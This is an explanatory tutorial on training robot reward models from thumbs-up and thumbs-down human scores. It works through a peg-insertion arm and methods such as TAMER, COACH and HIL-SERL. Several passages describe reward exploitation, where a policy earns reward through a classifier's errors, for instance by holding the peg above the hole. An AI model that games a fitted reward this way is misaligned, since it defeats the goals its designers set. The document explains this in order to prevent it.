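# Learning a Robot's Reward from Thumbs-Up and Thumbs-Down Scores

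## What it means to learn a reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down scores

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves at a task by trial and error. After each action the system receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. In a video game, the reward can be the game's points. A robot in a workshop has no built-in score, so somebody has to supply the reward. One way is to have a person, the instructor, mark recordings from the robot's cameras and other sensors as good or bad. Engineers then fit a function, the reward model, that predicts the instructor's mark for recordings nobody has reviewed, and the robot trains with those predictions as its reward.

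### The terms, on a peg and a hole

*PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) trained a real robot arm to push a peg into a matching hole, and its set-up illustrates the basic terms. An observation is what the robot's cameras and other sensors record at one moment. For this arm, it is two small colour images from cameras on the wrist, plus the position, orientation and velocity of the hand. An observation can leave out part of the true state of the world. For example, once the peg has entered the hole, no outside camera can see how far its tip is from the bottom.

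An action is a command to the arm. Here, the arm receives ten commands a second, each for a small change in the hand's position and orientation. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the robot uses to choose actions from observations. An episode is one attempt, from a starting position until success, failure or a time limit ends it.

The reward arrives at every step, and the policy's aim is the return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode with later rewards counting for less:

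G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts when it comes one step later. In *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, Poole and Lee (2021) describe a learner with γ near 0 as short-sighted and one with γ near 1 as far-sighted.

Suppose the arm receives a reward of 1 when the peg is in, which ends the episode, and 0 at every earlier step. Johannsmeier and Narang's finished policy needed 2.17 seconds on average, about 22 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return is 0.99²², or 0.80. A policy that takes twice as long gets 0.64, and one that never inserts the peg gets 0, so a higher return means more reliable and faster insertion. With a discount factor of 0.5, success 22 steps away would be worth less than a millionth at the start of the episode, far too little to distinguish a good first move from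 a bad one.

### Why not write the reward by hand

The peg task succeeds when the tip of the peg is at the bottom of the hole. This is simple to state, but a program that computes the reward needs the positions of the tip and the hole, and the observation contains neither. Its two images, each 128 by 128 pixels with three colour values per pixel, contain 98,304 numbers in total, and none of them is the depth of the peg. The position of the hand is a rough substitute at best, because the peg can shift slightly in the grip and the hole is only about 2 mm wider than the peg.

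An engineer can close this gap by writing a separate vision program that locates the objects, or by adding sensors. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists earlier projects that used thermal cameras to track liquids, motion capture to track objects, and an accelerometer to detect the state of a door. Each new task needs its own installation. Singh and colleagues also tried rewarding what is easy to measure. Their robot had to drape a cloth over a box, and the hand-written reward was the distance between the robot's hand and its target position. The robot moved its hand straight to the target and failed to drape the cloth.

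A person who looks at the same images can quickly tell whether the cloth hangs properly. Judging an outcome is often much easier than writing a program to judge it, and the method relies on this. But at ten observations a second, an hour of motion yields 36,000 observations, and the instructor would need thirty hours to judge them all at three seconds each. The reward model therefore learns from human judgements of a small number of observations and scores the rest.

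### The method in five steps

1. Record. The robot attempts the task, or a person guides it through, and a computer saves the observations. A ten-second attempt at the peg task yields about 100.

2. Score. The instructor looks at an observation and gives it a score, 1 for thumbs-up and 0 for thumbs-down. The output is a list of pairs, each an observation with its score. The list can be short: Singh and colleagues started each real-robot task with 80 images of success and put 25 to 75 further yes-or-no questions to the user during a training run.

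3. Fit. An algorithm takes the pairs and adjusts a neural network until its outputs match the scores as closely as it can manage. The result is the reward model. For any observation, scored or not, it returns a predicted score p, which estimates the probability that the instructor would give a thumbs-up.

4. Convert. A formula turns p into a reward and thereby sets the reward range, the lowest and highest reward the model can give in one step. Johannsmeier and Narang pay 1 when p exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. Singh and colleagues pay the logarithm of p, which can never rise above 0 but has no lower limit.

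5. Train. The reinforcement learning algorithm receives the observations, the actions and the rewards, and changes the policy so that its expected return goes up. Out comes a policy that can choose its actions without the instructor or the reward model.

These steps can run once or repeat in a loop. Johannsmeier and Narang fit their reward model before training begins. Singh and colleagues take new observations back to the instructor during training, then refit the model and continue. They do this because a policy in training reaches situations that were not in the first recordings, where the model's predictions may be wrong. The policy can then drift towards behaviour that earns reward through those errors, which is known as exploitation.

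### Right and wrong verdicts

The function in step 3 is a binary classifier, which sorts its inputs into two classes, here "the instructor would approve" and "the instructor would not". It returns a probability, so somebody has to choose a cut-off that turns the probability into a verdict. The verdict can be wrong in two ways. A false positive occurs when the model scores a bad observation as good, for example because the peg is standing upright just behind the hole and looks inserted from the camera's angle. If the peg is fully in but the model scores the observation as bad because a shadow covers the rim of the hole, the error is a false negative.

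Suppose that the peg is fully in the hole in 50 of 1,000 observations from early in training, and that the model recognises 45 of those and wrongly approves 19 (2%) of the other 950. Its accuracy is 97.6%, but 19 of the 64 rewards it gives, or about 30%, are for observations where the peg is not fully in. Because failures are so much more common than successes at this stage, a small error rate on failures produces a large share of the rewards.

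A false negative leaves a success unrewarded, which slows learning. A false positive rewards a failure, which the policy will then tend to repeat. Raising the cut-off makes false positives rarer and false negatives more common.

### Two meanings of "binary feedback"

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single observation or episode on its own, but some researchers use "binary feedback" to mean a comparison. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term when an annotator compares two states, or two video segments, from different attempts and enters 1 if the first is better and 0 otherwise.

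A thumbs-up or thumbs-down score and a choice between two clips are each recorded as a 0 or a 1, and a reward model can learn from either, but they carry different information. The Bradley-Terry model, the usual formula for choices, sets the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B at σ(r_A − r_B), where r_A and r_B are the clips' rewards and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Only the difference between the rewards matters, so rewards of 2 and 1 give the same probability, 0.73, as rewards of 102 and 101. Comparisons among failed insertions therefore can't show that they all failed, no matter how many are collected, whereas a thumbs-down on each one can.

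Two thumbs-down scores don't show which attempt came closer to success. Torne and colleagues consider this a drawback of success labels on long tasks, where a robot may almost never succeed and so gets very little to learn from. Singh and colleagues describe a difficulty with comparisons instead. Early in training, every attempt may be equally bad, so a person has trouble choosing between two of them. For a short task with a clear end, like the peg task, asking for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down seems more natural than asking for a comparison.

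### From TAMER to general reward models

Researchers were fitting models to people's approval before they used deep networks to do it. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had people watch a program play Tetris and send it positive or negative signals. They used supervised learning to fit a model to the signals, and the program made whichever move had the highest predicted reward. It looked no further ahead, because Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer had already weighed the move's long-term effects. The project's page at UT Austin describes this as a discount factor of 0. By its third game the program cleared about 66 lines, compared with 5 for the quickest self-taught program. The best self-taught programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands, but only after thousands of games.

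*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) combined human judgement with deep reinforcement learning that optimised a full, long-range return. People chose between clips one to two seconds long. With 700 such choices, simulated robots came close to the performance they reached when trained on the true reward. Because comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, the team rescaled the predicted rewards to an average of zero. The method needed little human input but many robot steps, which Singh and colleagues put at tens of millions. At ten steps a second, ten million steps take more than eleven days of uninterrupted motion, which is tolerable in a simulator but close to hopeless on a real arm.

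Success classifiers made the approach usable on real robots. In 2018 Fu and colleagues introduced VICE, a method in which the user supplies examples of success and the algorithm treats whatever the current policy reaches as examples of failure. Singh and colleagues reported that VICE needed around 50,000 examples when the observations were images, and millions of steps. Their 2019 version combined VICE with questions to the user and learned from images on a real arm in one to four hours. The trained policy inserted a book into a shelf in all ten test trials, while a policy trained against a classifier that was fitted once and never corrected failed in all ten. Ten trials is a small test, but the success rates were also 100% and 0% on both of the other real tasks.

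Five years later, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, made the per-task classifier part of their HIL-SERL system. The classifier gives a reward when the task is complete and zero otherwise. Because that reward is rare, the robot also learns from human demonstrations and corrections. Policies reached near-perfect success on almost all tasks, including parts of a motherboard assembly, after 1 to 2.5 hours of training.

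In all these systems, each new task needed a new reward model. The general reward models of 2026 take a description of the task as an input, so one model can serve many tasks. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that draw on large pretrained networks. Two of the best known are RoboReward, which grades a finished episode from 1 to 5, and Robometer, which returns estimates of progress and success as well as preferences between episodes. Both were trained on many robots and tasks, so Robometer's measured error rate is not an estimate of the error rate of a classifier fitted to one instructor's scores of one peg. The basic hazard is still the same, because in both cases a policy trains against a fitted function that is sometimes wrong. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), who are not the HIL-SERL team, found that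 such training can increase certain failures along with successes.

The general models have not replaced the small classifiers. Johannsmeier and Narang still trained a success classifier for the peg first, and *WoVR+* (2026) uses a separate lightweight image classifier for each task or stage. For training, it labels every frame from the first success onward as good, and all earlier frames and all failed attempts as bad. On the peg, Johannsmeier and Narang report success in all 100 test trials, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The result comes from one training run with one operator, whose demonstrations and corrections also shaped the policy, so it is stronger evidence for the whole system than for the classifier.

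General models appear to be weaker on precise work. In *Event2Reward* (2026), policies on three real insertion tasks averaged 60.0% success after 30 minutes of training with the paper's own reward model and 37.8% with Robometer. These figures are not directly comparable with the 100 out of 100, because the tasks, training time and amount of human help differ. On coarser tasks, the instructor may already be replaceable. In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), an automatic success detector, given three videos of success per task, replaced a person pressing a key while an arm learned to close a drawer, pick an apple and stack a cube. In the same experiment, RoboReward had trouble telling near-successes from true ones, which could be a problem for insertion, where a peg may stop a millimetre short.

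## What the instructor scores and how to read the score

A thumbs-up is recorded as a 1, and the reward it implies depends on what the instructor was judging. An algorithm's designer has to decide this before the algorithm can use the score, and researchers have built systems on three different interpretations. The instructor may mean that the situation in the picture is good, that the robot's action was good given everything that will follow from it, or that the action was better than what this robot usually does.

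### One clip, three readings

In one clip from the peg task, the tip of the peg rests on the rim, a few millimetres from the hole. The arm lifts the peg and starts to approach again from above, and the instructor gives a thumbs-up.

Suppose the arm had three options at that moment. Sliding the peg sideways would put it in the hole in 10 steps, lifting it and approaching again would take 40, and pressing down would jam the peg and make the attempt fail. With a reward of 1 for insertion and a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 for sliding, 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67 for lifting and 0 for pressing.

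If the score is about the state, it applies to the last observation in the clip, which shows the peg in the air above the hole. The reward model learns to give a high reward to any observation that looks like this one, however the robot got there. If the standard is "the peg is in the hole", the thumbs-up was a mistake and the score should have been 0. Because of that mistake, the robot could earn reward by holding the peg in the air.

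TAMER attaches the score to a situation and an action, in this case lifting when the peg is on the rim. The score represents the action value Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s. The value for lifting stays at 0.67 however skilled the robot becomes, as long as the same events follow.

The third reading comes from MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats the score as an estimate of the advantage:

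A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average of the action values in state s, weighted by how often the current policy picks each action. If a beginner robot presses down 90% of the time and picks each of the other actions 5% of the time, V is 0.08. Lifting has an action value of 0.67, so its advantage is 0.67 − 0.08 = +0.59 and a thumbs-up is right. Later, when the robot slides 90% of the time, V is 0.85. The same lift in the same state now has an advantage of 0.67 − 0.85 = −0.18 and should get a thumbs-down.

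| Reading | What the score describes | Correct value, beginner | Correct value, skilled robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | peg in the air above the hole | 0 | 0 |
| TAMER | lifting from the rim | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| COACH | lifting, compared with the robot's habits | +0.59 | −0.18 |

COACH also uses the score differently, updating the policy's parameters θ directly instead of fitting a reward model. Each score f changes them by Δθ = α · f · ∇log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s and α is a step size. A positive score makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

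### Why TAMER looks only one step ahead

TAMER relies on the trainer to weigh an action's long-term effects. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argue that this spares the algorithm from having to work out which earlier actions deserve credit for a reward. That problem is difficult in ordinary reinforcement learning because a reward can arrive long after the action that earned it. An attentive trainer responds within moments, so the algorithm can treat the score as a label for the action.

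Adding up such scores over time would count the future twice. An instructor might approve every step of both the slide and the detour, stopping when the peg is in. With a discount factor of 0.99, the 10 steps of the slide are worth 9.6 and the 40 steps of the detour are worth 33.1, so a robot that maximises the sum takes the detour. With a discount factor of 0, the robot gains nothing by taking a longer route.

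Five years later, Knox and Stone tested this with real trainers in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014). In tasks that ended at a goal, performance was best at low discount factors and fell steeply as the factor approached 1, partly because people give more praise than blame. They also found that earlier projects with human rewards had mostly used discount factors below the 0.9 or more usual for programmed rewards. One apparent exception used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for 0.134 of its value.

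The one-step approach forces the instructor to micromanage, because a model of approved moves contains a way of doing the task but not its goal. If somebody puts a box in the arm's usual path, the old approvals still steer the arm along that path. A reward for "peg in the hole" remains correct, and a policy that looks ahead can search for a way round. Knox and Stone got good results with a discount factor of 0.99 by making the task continuous, so that reaching the goal sent the agent back to the start without ending the episode. Their algorithm for this, VI-TAMER, fits the reward model as TAMER does and then plans ahead with it. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the same arrangement as a general form of TAMER.

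The discount factor therefore has to match what the score means. A success classifier, like the one for the peg, scores states. A policy trained on it has to account for future rewards, because most good moves happen before the robot reaches a state that gets a thumbs-up.

### Scores change with the robot's behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues also tested whether people judge an action against the robot's habits. They asked participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, the participant set a slider between −50 and +50, with labels that included scolding and a mild electric shock on one side and praise and treats on the other.

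Each participant trained one of three scripted dogs. In the first two episodes, the "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, the "alright" dog took a detour around them, and the "good" dog took the shortest permitted path. In the third episode, all three dogs took the detour, so the first step of that episode was the same for every participant and only the dog's history differed.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean score for the same step | Median | Standard deviation |
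|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

The "bad" group differed significantly from each of the others (p < 0.01). Given only two buttons, the typical participant would presumably have approved of the step after bad behaviour and disapproved of it otherwise.

The result is good evidence that history matters, but it fits the advantage formula less well. An action the robot always takes has an advantage of zero, because V(s) then equals Q(s, a). The "alright" dog had taken the detour every time, so its scores should have been near zero, but they were clearly negative. Participants may have compared the dog with the shortest path as well as with its own past. The researchers told participants beforehand how good their dog was and showed them examples, which probably made the comparison more noticeable than it would be in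 a workshop.

A more recent study weakly supports the same conclusion. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), participants trained two robots in turn and gave the first an average overall rating of 3.86 (±0.86) and the second 3.35 (±1.44). The researchers suspect people used the first robot as a baseline for the second. But the ratings varied a lot, and a broken gripper on the second day also lowered people's opinions.

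The scores used to train a reward model can go out of date as the robot improves, even if the instructor made no mistakes. Suppose the instructor approves the lift from the rim 30 times while the robot is a beginner, then rejects it 10 times once the robot can slide the peg in. A model that treats all 40 scores alike predicts about 0.75 for a move that the instructor now rejects every time. Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, though they hadn't tested it, and they recommended learning algorithms that can adapt to such changes. Engineers can also date every score and give recent ones more weight. COACH applies each score to the policy the person has just watched, then discards it. This requires the instructor to be there throughout training, whereas a reward model can go on scoring after the person has left.

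MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned the three simple ones but not the two that the trainer built up from parts. The only trainer was one of the paper's authors, who used teaching strategies that COACH is designed to exploit, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the methods would perform with ordinary users.

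One of TAMER's failures in that experiment depends on how the scores are coded. The trainer first rewarded the robot for staying near the ball with many rapid button presses, which added up to a large score. When the trainer later rewarded the same behaviour with a single press, TAMER's estimate for staying fell below its estimate for driving forward because the new score was smaller, and the robot drove off. Scores of 0 and 1 rule out this failure, because another thumbs-up can only pull the predicted score towards 1, but they don't protect against an instructor who switches from thumbs-up to thumbs-down as standards rise.

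### Frames, segments and whole episodes

An instructor can score a single frame, a clip of a few seconds or a whole attempt. Scoring a single frame makes it clear which observation the score belongs to. But a frame of the peg above the hole doesn't show whether the arm is about to insert it or has just pulled it out.

In *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020), an operator watched recorded play from two Atari games and separately marked states and actions as good or bad. FRESH turned the predicted judgements into small bonuses on top of the game's own points. In Bowling, the agent scored high with judgements of actions alone and slightly higher with both kinds. It did poorly with judgements of states alone, even though each state consisted of four consecutive frames.

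This result probably doesn't apply to the end of the peg task. A Bowling score depends on where the player releases the ball and steers it, and the frame before a good throw can look much like the frame before a bad one. An inserted peg usually looks different from an uninserted one, and Singh and colleagues successfully trained real robots on yes-or-no judgements of single images. For the approach to the hole, the Bowling result may be more relevant than theirs.

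Short clips show motion, and scoring them takes less of the instructor's time than scoring single frames. In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) had people score 200 three-second clips with a good or bad button. The whole session took 29 minutes and 22 seconds on average, or about nine seconds per clip. At that pace, an hour of robot motion would take three hours to score, a tenth of the time needed for single frames. However, each clip in that study showed only one action. The peg arm makes 30 small movements in three seconds, so a thumbs-down doesn't show which of them was wrong.

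A score for the whole episode takes the least effort to give but is the least specific. One thumbs-down covers about 100 observations from a ten-second attempt, even if the first 90 were fine. Instructors may also be answering different questions when they give it. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), people rated after each robot video how far they agreed that the robot had succeeded and, separately, whether its behaviour surprised them and whether they would let it do the task again. One thumbs-up could mix all three answers. Participants could also see information about the robot's performance while they answered. Hiding such information would be safer when collecting training scores, since the dog experiment suggests that expectations change the score.

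For tasks with a clear end, a compromise is to ask the instructor when the task was first complete. A program can then label earlier frames 0 and later frames 1, as in *WoVR+*, so one judgement yields about 100 frame scores. But the labels are wrong if the peg slips out again, so the instructor should also mark when a success ends.

### Late scores and missing scores

An instructor who scores a moving robot reacts late. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, which is two to eight steps for an arm that acts ten times a second. If the computer attached each score to the latest step, it could assign a thumbs-up for a good alignment to the jam that followed.

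TAMER spreads each score over several recent steps. Knox and Stone start from a probability density f(x) for the delay, where x is the number of seconds between the event and the button press. The credit for a step that began tᵢ seconds ago and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds ago is the probability that the person was responding to it:

cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ

The credits add up to 1. If every delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds is equally likely, the peg arm's two latest steps get no credit, the six before them get 1/6 each, and older steps get none. The choice of delay density can matter a good deal at this speed. *Deep TAMER* (2017), which replaced TAMER's linear model with a deep network, tried a window from 0.28 to 4.0 seconds. That window would spread the credit for one press over about 37 of the arm's steps.

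COACH applies each score to the step taken a fixed delay earlier (0.198 seconds on the TurtleBot) and, with decreasing weight, to the steps before it. For ordinary scores, the weight shrank by a factor of 0.95 per step, so an action one second earlier got about a fifth of the full weight. For a special score of +4, the factor was 0.9999, which let the trainer reward a long sequence at once.

If a thumbs-up is coded as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0, splitting a thumbs-up across six observations gives each a score of 0.17, which a classifier would treat as close to a thumbs-down. TAMER's trainers gave positive and negative signals, so this problem didn't arise, because a sixth of a positive signal is still positive. With scores of 0 and 1, it is better to keep the score at 1 and use the credit as a weight, so that each of the six observations counts as one sixth of an example.

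Recordings largely remove the problem, because the instructor can pause on the observation in question. Xiao and colleagues suggest replaying the action in slow motion, and participants in the 2026 study of robot videos could rewind them.

A missing score is harder to interpret than a late one. TAMER makes no update when the trainer is silent because, as Knox and Stone point out, the trainer may have stopped paying attention or left satisfied with the result. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) keeps this rule in its version of TAMER, and COACH also leaves the policy unchanged when the trainer is silent. But silence sometimes carries information. Trainers tend to give less feedback as the robot improves, so silence can mean that the robot is doing well. Knox and Stone also describe a possible trainer who rewards every correct move and no others, so that silence means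 disapproval. MacGlashan and colleagues mention an earlier method, SABL, which can estimate how often a particular trainer gives explicit praise or criticism. Without such an estimate, recording silence as 0 is risky because it could record a well-learned behaviour as a string of thumbs-downs.

FRESH also lets the operator press "not sure" to pass over a state or action they can't judge, and "skip" to pass over the rest of a recording that already has enough scores. It doesn't train on anything passed over. Xiao and colleagues value both buttons for saving the operator time, and "not sure" should also keep guesses out of the data. But the reward model then has few examples of the cases that are hard to judge, such as a peg that may be a millimetre short. Those observations are worth keeping in a separate list so that someone can score them later with a better view or a measurement.

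### Two options or eleven

A thumbs-up gives a perfect insertion and a barely acceptable one the same score. A scale from 0 to 10 could tell them apart, but only if people use it consistently, and Yu and colleagues tested whether they do.

The researchers recruited 90 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them clips of a robot arm trying to reach and press a green button. One group of 45 scored each clip as good or bad, and the other 45 scored it from 0 to 10. The 200 clips consisted of 100 clips, each shown twice, from three successful and three failed attempts. The researchers didn't tell participants that the clips repeated, and three robot experts in a pilot test had not noticed.

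| How the study counts agreement between the two viewings | Share of clips |
|---|---|
| Good or bad: same answer | 76.3% |
| 0 to 10: same number | 25.2% |
| 0 to 10: within one point | 58.2% |
| 0 to 10: within two points | 77.7% |

People reversed their good-or-bad verdict on nearly one clip in four, even though the task was chosen because it is easy to understand. The 76.3% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because random clicking would produce 50%. On the 11-point scale, random answers would fall within two points of each other about 40% of the time. If a two-point difference doesn't matter, the 11-point scores were at least as consistent as the binary ones after allowing for chance.

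Individual scoring patterns also changed significantly between the two viewings for 15 of the 45 binary scorers and 27 of the 45 ten-point scorers. The average binary scorer's pattern differed significantly from those of 58.1% of the group, compared with 84.4% for the average ten-point scorer. Pooling scores from several instructors therefore mixes several standards, and a scale with more steps seems to make this worse. The ten-point scale did not take noticeably longer to use, at 29 minutes and 56 seconds per session.

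Yu and colleagues then trained a separate TAMER model on each participant's scores and ran it ten times on the real robot. They measured performance by a programmed reward, with possible totals from −50 to 14. Models trained on ten-point scores, with 5 subtracted so that low scores became negative, averaged 0.90 points less than models trained on binary scores. The researchers also tested a method called STEADY, which sorts a person's scores into a high group and a low group, placing each new score in whichever group keeps the two furthest apart, and then weights the score by its position within its group. With STEADY, the ten-point scores beat the binary scores by 4.22 points and the ten-point scores with only 5 subtracted by 5.12.

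So the extra detail helped only after the algorithm had adapted to how the individual used the scale. Treating every score above 5 as good did worse than asking the person for good or bad directly. The evidence comes from one simple task and from the team that designed STEADY, but it is a reason to record a number where quality varies, such as how gently the arm inserts the peg. A scale would add little when the question is only whether the peg is in.

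### Scores compared with pairwise choices

Choices between two clips determine only the differences between rewards, so they leave the zero point unknown. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down sets the zero point, because the instructor has to decide whether each clip is good enough. A ten-point score sets it only if we know which score that instructor considers good enough. Yu and colleagues put this threshold at 5 for their unprocessed scores, although some participants gave high numbers to nearly everything.

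The zero point matters whenever the robot's behaviour affects how long an episode lasts. If adding a constant makes every step's reward positive, a slow attempt can earn more than a fast one, as the approved detour did when its scores were added up.

Choices between clips have an advantage over thumbs-up and thumbs-down scores when the instructor's standards drift. Suppose an instructor privately values a clean insertion at 2, a slow one at 1 and a jam at −1, and approves anything above zero. After a week of good attempts, the instructor becomes stricter and lowers every value by 1.5. The values are now 0.5, −0.5 and −2.5, so the slow insertion changes from thumbs-up to thumbs-down. The differences between successive values are still 1 and 2, and the Bradley-Terry model depends only on differences, not on a zero point, so it predicts the same choices as before. This holds only if the stricter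 standard lowers the values of both clips equally.

Xiao and colleagues point out that non-experts find it easy to compare attempts, but that the method assumes a consistent order among them. If a person prefers a fast attempt to a gentle one, the gentle one to a tidy one, and the tidy one to the fast one, no set of rewards can reproduce those choices. For a reward that depends on both success and quality, a team could use thumbs-up scores to define success and comparisons to rank the successful attempts.

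### A scoring instruction for the peg task

Written instructions can remove some of these ambiguities before the first score. Knox and Stone (2009) give a useful example in *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. They warned their trainers not to score a move before it was complete and, for Tetris, allowed them to give no score. They also suggested criticising more and praising less until the wanted action appeared, and then praising it heavily. This may work for live training, but it makes the score depend on the robot's recent behaviour, so it does not suit a reward model that will keep the scores.

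For the peg, the simplest standard is the state reading, "Is the peg fully in the hole at this moment?" The answer doesn't depend on the robot's skill. If the arm inserts the peg and later dislodges it, marking every observation of that attempt as bad would give identical pictures of an inserted peg a 1 in one recording and a 0 in another, and the reward model could only learn an average. Under the instruction below, the instructor therefore scores each moment as it stands and records the outcome of the attempt separately.

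1. Look at the paused observation. Give a thumbs-up if the tip of the peg is at the bottom of the correct hole, and a thumbs-down if it is not.
2. Give a thumbs-down to a peg that is nearly in, tilted and stuck, or standing behind the hole, however close it looks.
3. Ignore speed, smoothness and effort. A clumsy insertion gets a thumbs-up, and a beautiful approach that is not finished gets a thumbs-down.
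4. Do not compare the robot with its earlier attempts, and do not score what you expect it to do next.
5. It does not matter whether the gripper is still holding the peg.
6. If a shadow, the gripper or the camera angle stops you from telling, press "not sure". An observation without a score stays out of the training data.
7. Each session includes 20 observations that you have scored before, in random places. If you change your verdict on more than two of them, stop and reread these rules before going on.
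8. If the peg goes in and comes out again, give a thumbs-up to the observations in which it is fully in and a thumbs-down to every observation from the moment it starts to rise. Record the attempt as a success only if the peg is fully in at the end.

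## Fitting a model that predicts the score

The algorithm fits the reward model using a loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the instructor's scores.

### The loss

When the model predicts p for an observation, it assigns probability p to a thumbs-up and 1 − p to a thumbs-down. If y is the score the instructor actually gave, one expression covers both cases:

P(y) = pʸ(1 − p)¹⁻ʸ

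If the scores are independent, the probability of the whole list is the product of these terms, and a good model makes the recorded list probable. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign makes smaller values better:

L = −Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

This is the cross-entropy loss. A thumbs-up adds −ln p to it and a thumbs-down adds −ln(1 − p), so a confident wrong prediction increases the loss a lot.

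Suppose 20 observations look so alike that the network gives them all the same p, and the instructor approved 18 of them. The cross-entropy is −18 ln p − 2 ln(1 − p). Another common loss, the squared error, is 18(1 − p)² + 2p².

| Prediction p | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 13.86 | 5.00 |
| 0.90 | 6.50 | 1.80 |
| 0.99 | 9.39 | 1.96 |

With 18 thumbs-ups and 2 thumbs-downs, both losses are smallest when the prediction p is 0.9. Setting the slope of either loss to zero gives 18(1 − p) = 2p, and in general the best prediction for k thumbs-ups out of n is k/n. If a team codes thumbs-down as −1 instead of 0, the squared error is smallest at the average of the new codes, (18 − 2)/20 = 0.8. This is equivalent to 0.9 on the original scale, since 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, but anyone who reads 0.8 as a probability will think the instructor approved 16 of the 20 instead of 18.

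The losses differ in how strongly they correct a mistake. A network usually computes an unbounded number z, the logit, and converts it to a probability p = σ(z). The slope with respect to z is p − y for cross-entropy and 2(p − y)p(1 − p) for squared error. If the model predicts 0.01 for an observation that got a thumbs-up, the slope is −0.99 for cross-entropy and about −0.02 for squared error. Squared error corrects this confident mistake about fifty times more weakly, which is a good reason to prefer cross-entropy for a neural network. Squared error is convenient in theory, and Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, use it to fit the probability that a person calls an action good and prove how many answers their algorithm needs.

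In practice no two camera images are identical, so the network averages scores over images with similar internal features, rather than over 20 copies of one observation. If those features don't distinguish a peg in the hole from a peg behind it, the network predicts the same score for both, whichever loss the engineers choose.

### The HIL-SERL recipe

Starting from a network already trained on other images gives the model good features. For HIL-SERL, Luo and colleagues added a two-layer network on top of a pretrained ResNet-10, a small image network with ten layers, to turn its features into a prediction. They trained with cross-entropy and Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size to each parameter, using a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for 100 iterations.

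The operator steers the arm through the task with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller that moves in six directions, and presses its button when the task is complete. The computer saves images taken while the button is pressed with a 1 and all others with a 0. A typical data set has about 200 good and 1,000 bad observations from roughly ten attempts of ten seconds each, and takes about five minutes to collect. For some tasks, the team then recorded more images of the kinds the classifier got wrong. On the peg task, an operator might hold the peg just behind the hole and record those images with a 0.

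Luo and colleagues report the classifier's accuracy for each task alongside the trained policies' results. The imitation policies in this table learned by copying people and, except on the object-flipping task, had the same number of episodes and corrections as HIL-SERL.

| Task | Classifier accuracy | Robot training (hours) | Imitation success | HIL-SERL success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card insertion | 97% | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
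| Solid-state drive assembly | 95% | 1 | 79% | 100% |
| USB grasp and insertion | 96% | 2.5 | 26% | 100% |
| Cable clipping | 97% | 1.25 | 95% | 100% |
| Car dashboard assembly | 98% | 2 | 41% | 100% |
| Handover between two arms | 99% | 2.5 | 79% | 100% |
| Timing belt assembly | 96% | 6 | 2% | 100% |
| Object flipping in a pan | 97% | 1 | 46% | 100% |

Each success rate comes from 100 trials. A classifier with 95% accuracy was enough for a 100% success rate, and the table can't show whether 99% accuracy is any better, because every policy reached 100% success. The classifier was not sufficient by itself. On the three tasks where the team removed both the demonstrations and the corrections, success fell to 0%. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, success was 48% for the memory card, 0% for the dashboard and 100% for flipping.

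For one other task, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, a person rather than a classifier scored each episode at its end. An episode lasts at most 20 steps, or two seconds, and someone has to reset the scene anyway, so pressing a button to give the score adds little work.

### What later systems changed

Johannsmeier and Narang ran HIL-SERL again on four insertion tasks. It succeeded in 100% of trials on the peg and 99% on a factory fixture, but only 88% on a memory card (the average of five training runs) and 85% on a busbar, a metal bar that carries current. When they replaced the low-level controller that moves the arm, success rose to 99% on the memory card and 98% on the busbar. They used the same classifier procedure throughout, so the shortfall probably came from the arm's motion, not the reward.

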